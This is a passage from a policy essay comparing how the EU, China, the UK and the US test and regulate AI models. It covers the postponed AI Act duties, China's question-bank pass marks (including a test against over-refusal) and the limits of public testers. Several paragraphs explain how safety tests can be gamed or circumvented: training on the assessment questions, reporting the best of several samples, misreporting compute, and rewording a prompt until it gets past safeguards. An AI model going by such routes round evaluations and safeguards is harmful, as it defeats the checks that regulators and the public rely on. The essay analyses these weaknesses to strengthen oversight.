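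Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews and continuing assessment by experts. This would be better than waiting for a complaint, but no single threshold can exclude weak models and still include efficient ones. The Commission could raise the threshold and compensate by designating dangerous models individually. To do that, it needs to know what models below the threshold can do and whether developers report their computation honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no regulator has an independent technical way to check those reports.

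### Late standards and postponed duties

The Act separately regulates high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. The private standards bodies writing the detailed methods were supposed to finish before most of the duties applied on 2 August 2026.

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028, seven years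 after the Commission proposed it.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed compliance so that companies would have the standards and guidelines first. That is fair to the companies, which would otherwise have had to guess what an inspector would accept. But the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. The postponement also sets an awkward precedent, because companies will have the same argument for another extension if the standards are late again.

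The legislature moved faster than the standards committees. The amendments became law about eight months after the Commission proposed them in November 2025, while the standards work had been going on for over three years. Hadfield and Clark thought private standards committees were undemocratic. The AI Act's delays add a practical objection, since such a committee can delay a public law by missing its deadline.

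The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people who haven't consented. Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over such images made with its Grok tool. The ban took effect on 2 December, eleven months after the investigation opened. Legislators can evidently update a law quickly when the harm is obvious and the rule fits in a sentence, but agreeing on how to test hiring software for bias is more complicated.

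For the licensing layer, the Act relies on an old European arrangement. Some high-risk products need a certificate from a notified body, which is an organisation, often a private company, approved by a national authority. The criteria for approval, such as independence and technical competence, are general enough to last. But the manufacturer chooses the notified body and, as under Gujarat's old system, pays it, so part of the EU's public regulation has the private regulator's conflict of interest. The Omnibus kept these checks narrow. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a manufacturer that can assess its own product under existing product law doesn't need an outside assessor just because it has added a high-risk AI system.

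### The Code of Practice and what the AI Office can test

For general-purpose models, the EU took a faster route to detailed rules. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025, with input from companies and other groups. The Code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the law. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, and Meta did not. The small group of appointed drafters may have finished this quickly because they didn't need industry committees to reach consensus.

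Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate revisions of such codes "as appropriate", particularly as standards emerge. The article sets no interval, so the Code could go unrevised for years. The Commission can also clarify the Code without rewriting it. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code came out, it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which interprets one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The study draws on the text's wording and purpose and on related laws, and ends with a checklist. Interpretation of this kind can fill gaps, much as Hadfield and Clark's expert group would by deciding what "state-of-the-art" means, but this study gives advice about job descriptions, not tests.

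The Code leaves most testing to developers, who describe their methods in their own safety frameworks, but the AI Office can check their work. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an evaluation, it can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate for its ten days with Claude Opus 5.5 and could have been refused.

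The AI Office has used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act cautiously so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself as a further step if the information it gathers is insufficient. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, which affected the EU, and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

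In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups urged the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. This reliance on self-declaration seems to be the weakest part of the European system, because a company that misreports its results risks a fine only if the AI Office can detect it.

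The EU's AI Office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser, has a panel of 60 independent experts, and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, cites the panel's advice and the Act's coverage of a model's whole life cycle as reasons to think the rules can keep up. The claim about the life cycle is open to doubt, because *Beyond Training* criticises the Act's exemptions for models that companies use only internally, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model.

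### China's fixed pass marks

Chinese regulators have gone much further than the EU in specifying tests. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, is a national standard for generative AI services that can shape public opinion. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration of services with the authorities. Companies can use its methods to assess themselves, and officials and outside testers can use it as a reference.

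The tests draw on three banks of questions, for which the standard sets minimum sizes and pass marks.

| What the test measures | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Whether the model refuses prohibited questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

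The third test stops a developer from passing the second with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't avoid sensitive subjects. The question bank for the first test must cover 31 types of risk, from inciting subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy.

The standard fixes the pass marks but requires companies to update the question banks at least once a month, and a separate library of at least 10,000 keywords at least once a week. This suits a fast-moving technology because when people find a new way to get prohibited answers, testers can add it to the bank without officials having to amend the standard. No US or European rule described so far requires anything like monthly updates.

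But the standard doesn't say how much of a bank must change or whether the new questions must be harder. A company that builds its own bank could replace a few easy questions with other easy ones. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model during training and then retesting it. It doesn't clearly require different questions for the final assessment, so a company could train a model on the same questions later used to assess it.

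Small samples can also let a company get a substandard model through the test. Suppose a model refuses 93 percent of prohibited questions, which is below the standard. If it must refuse 285 of 300 randomly drawn questions to pass, it has about a 10 percent chance of passing. If the company could draw ten samples and report the best one, that chance would rise to about two in three. An official could prevent this by choosing the questions and allowing only one attempt.

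Even an honest pass would be weak evidence that a model resists determined misuse. If a model answers 5 percent of prohibited requests, someone who tries 20 wordings of a request has a 64 percent chance of getting an answer, assuming the attempts are independent. That chance may be tolerable for rude or biased content, but it would be much too high for instructions for making a nerve agent. The standard's list of 31 risks doesn't specifically include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of human control, although broad categories such as endangering national security might cover some cases. The test questions can change every month, but the list of risks changes only when the committee revises the standard.

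Those revisions have taken longer. The committee behind the standard published its first technical document in February 2024 and a draft standard that May. It issued the final text in April 2025 and brought it into force that November. An earlier version, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, already had the question banks and the refusal test. The final version mostly adds detail on good practice, such as keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data.

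Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, alongside universities and a police research institute. Companies that have to pass the tests therefore had a say in them, much as in California's working groups. In its note on the final version, CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies replace their models quickly.

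There is little evidence on whether a high score means that a service is safe in use. IIHS could compare its crash ratings with driver deaths. A Chinese regulator could likewise compare test scores with the harmful answers that users report, because companies must monitor their services and accept complaints. The standard doesn't call for that comparison. Without it, a 95 percent pass rate is much better evidence of how a model handles the question bank than of what happens when people use it.

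### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models themselves instead of setting pass marks for others. Neither can order a developer to do anything, and developers give them access voluntarily. No law fixes which tests they run, so they can replace a test about as freely as METR can.

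CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST reports that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do. Specialists from across government take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were written to allow a quick response to advances in AI.

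The US government also keeps some test data to itself. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Hidden questions stay useful for longer, like the secret attacks in Clark and Hadfield's drone example. In October a private company, Scale AI, published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way to help government agencies judge a model's risks. The partnership is a practical way for a small public body to get new tests, but it also brings back a conflict of interest, because Meta, whose models such a test might assess, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

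Britain's AISI has far more money than its US counterpart, CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The gap seems to affect the results. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's published account of its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

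CAISI may have found some that it kept secret, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But AISI's findings do suggest that it is keeping up. Models can't saturate this kind of testing as they can a fixed test, because the testers look for new ways past each model's safeguards. It is harder to know when to stop, because a search that finds nothing might have been too short.

AISI also lacks regulatory powers, but Transformer considers it more influential within its government than CAISI is. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the country's cybersecurity agency. CAISI's technical experts had little say when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, or when the US government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, but Transformer attributes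 the decision mainly to a contest among people with access to the president.

### Powers, pay and politics

Being public doesn't by itself give a regulator power over developers or independence from them. The EU's AI Office can compel a developer to open its records, but AISI and CAISI need permission, as METR does. A developer can't withdraw fees from a public tester, but where testing is voluntary it can offer less access next time, and only a legal duty removes that pressure.

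Governments' more distinctive advantage is secret information. To judge whether a model helps with a biological or chemical weapon, testers need to know which steps are hard, and governments don't want to publish that. A private regulator would need security clearances and would have to rely on officials to share what they know. For these risks, government testers probably have better questions than any private firm could write. They have no such advantage in measuring how well a model does AI research, where the AI companies have the best information.

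Pay is a serious handicap for public testers. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold almost 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. If one specialist with enough computing power cost $500,000 a year, CAISI's budget would pay for 20. One estimate cited earlier put the cost of testing frontier models at about $25 million, more than twice that budget. A private regulator could pass such costs on to its clients. A government could also do so by charging developers a levy, and it could exempt testers from civil-service pay scales, so the handicap is more a choice than a fixed limit of public bodies.

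Political reversal is harder to fix. In April 2026 the Trump administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares and moved across the country for the job. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but had no permanent head. Officials had also asked it to report informally to a White House office.

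Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials would soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. The result would then be much like a lenient private audit, even though no developer had paid for it. Outsiders would struggle to detect the interference because they can't compare an unpublished assessment with other evidence.

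CAISI is unusually exposed to political pressure because no statute establishes it. The AI Office is based in EU law, so it would be harder to silence, but it faces pressure too. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". An official deciding whether to fine an American AI developer would have to consider that threat.

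Licensed private regulators might withstand a change of government better than a public testing agency, since an administration would have to silence several of them. But it could also revoke their licences or stop acting on their reports. A statute could make a public agency less vulnerable to such a change by fixing the director's term, guaranteeing funding for several years, and requiring the agency to publish its conclusions within a set time. The publication requirement would also help most with out-of-date tests, because other researchers could see which tests the agency still used and try harder ones on the same models.
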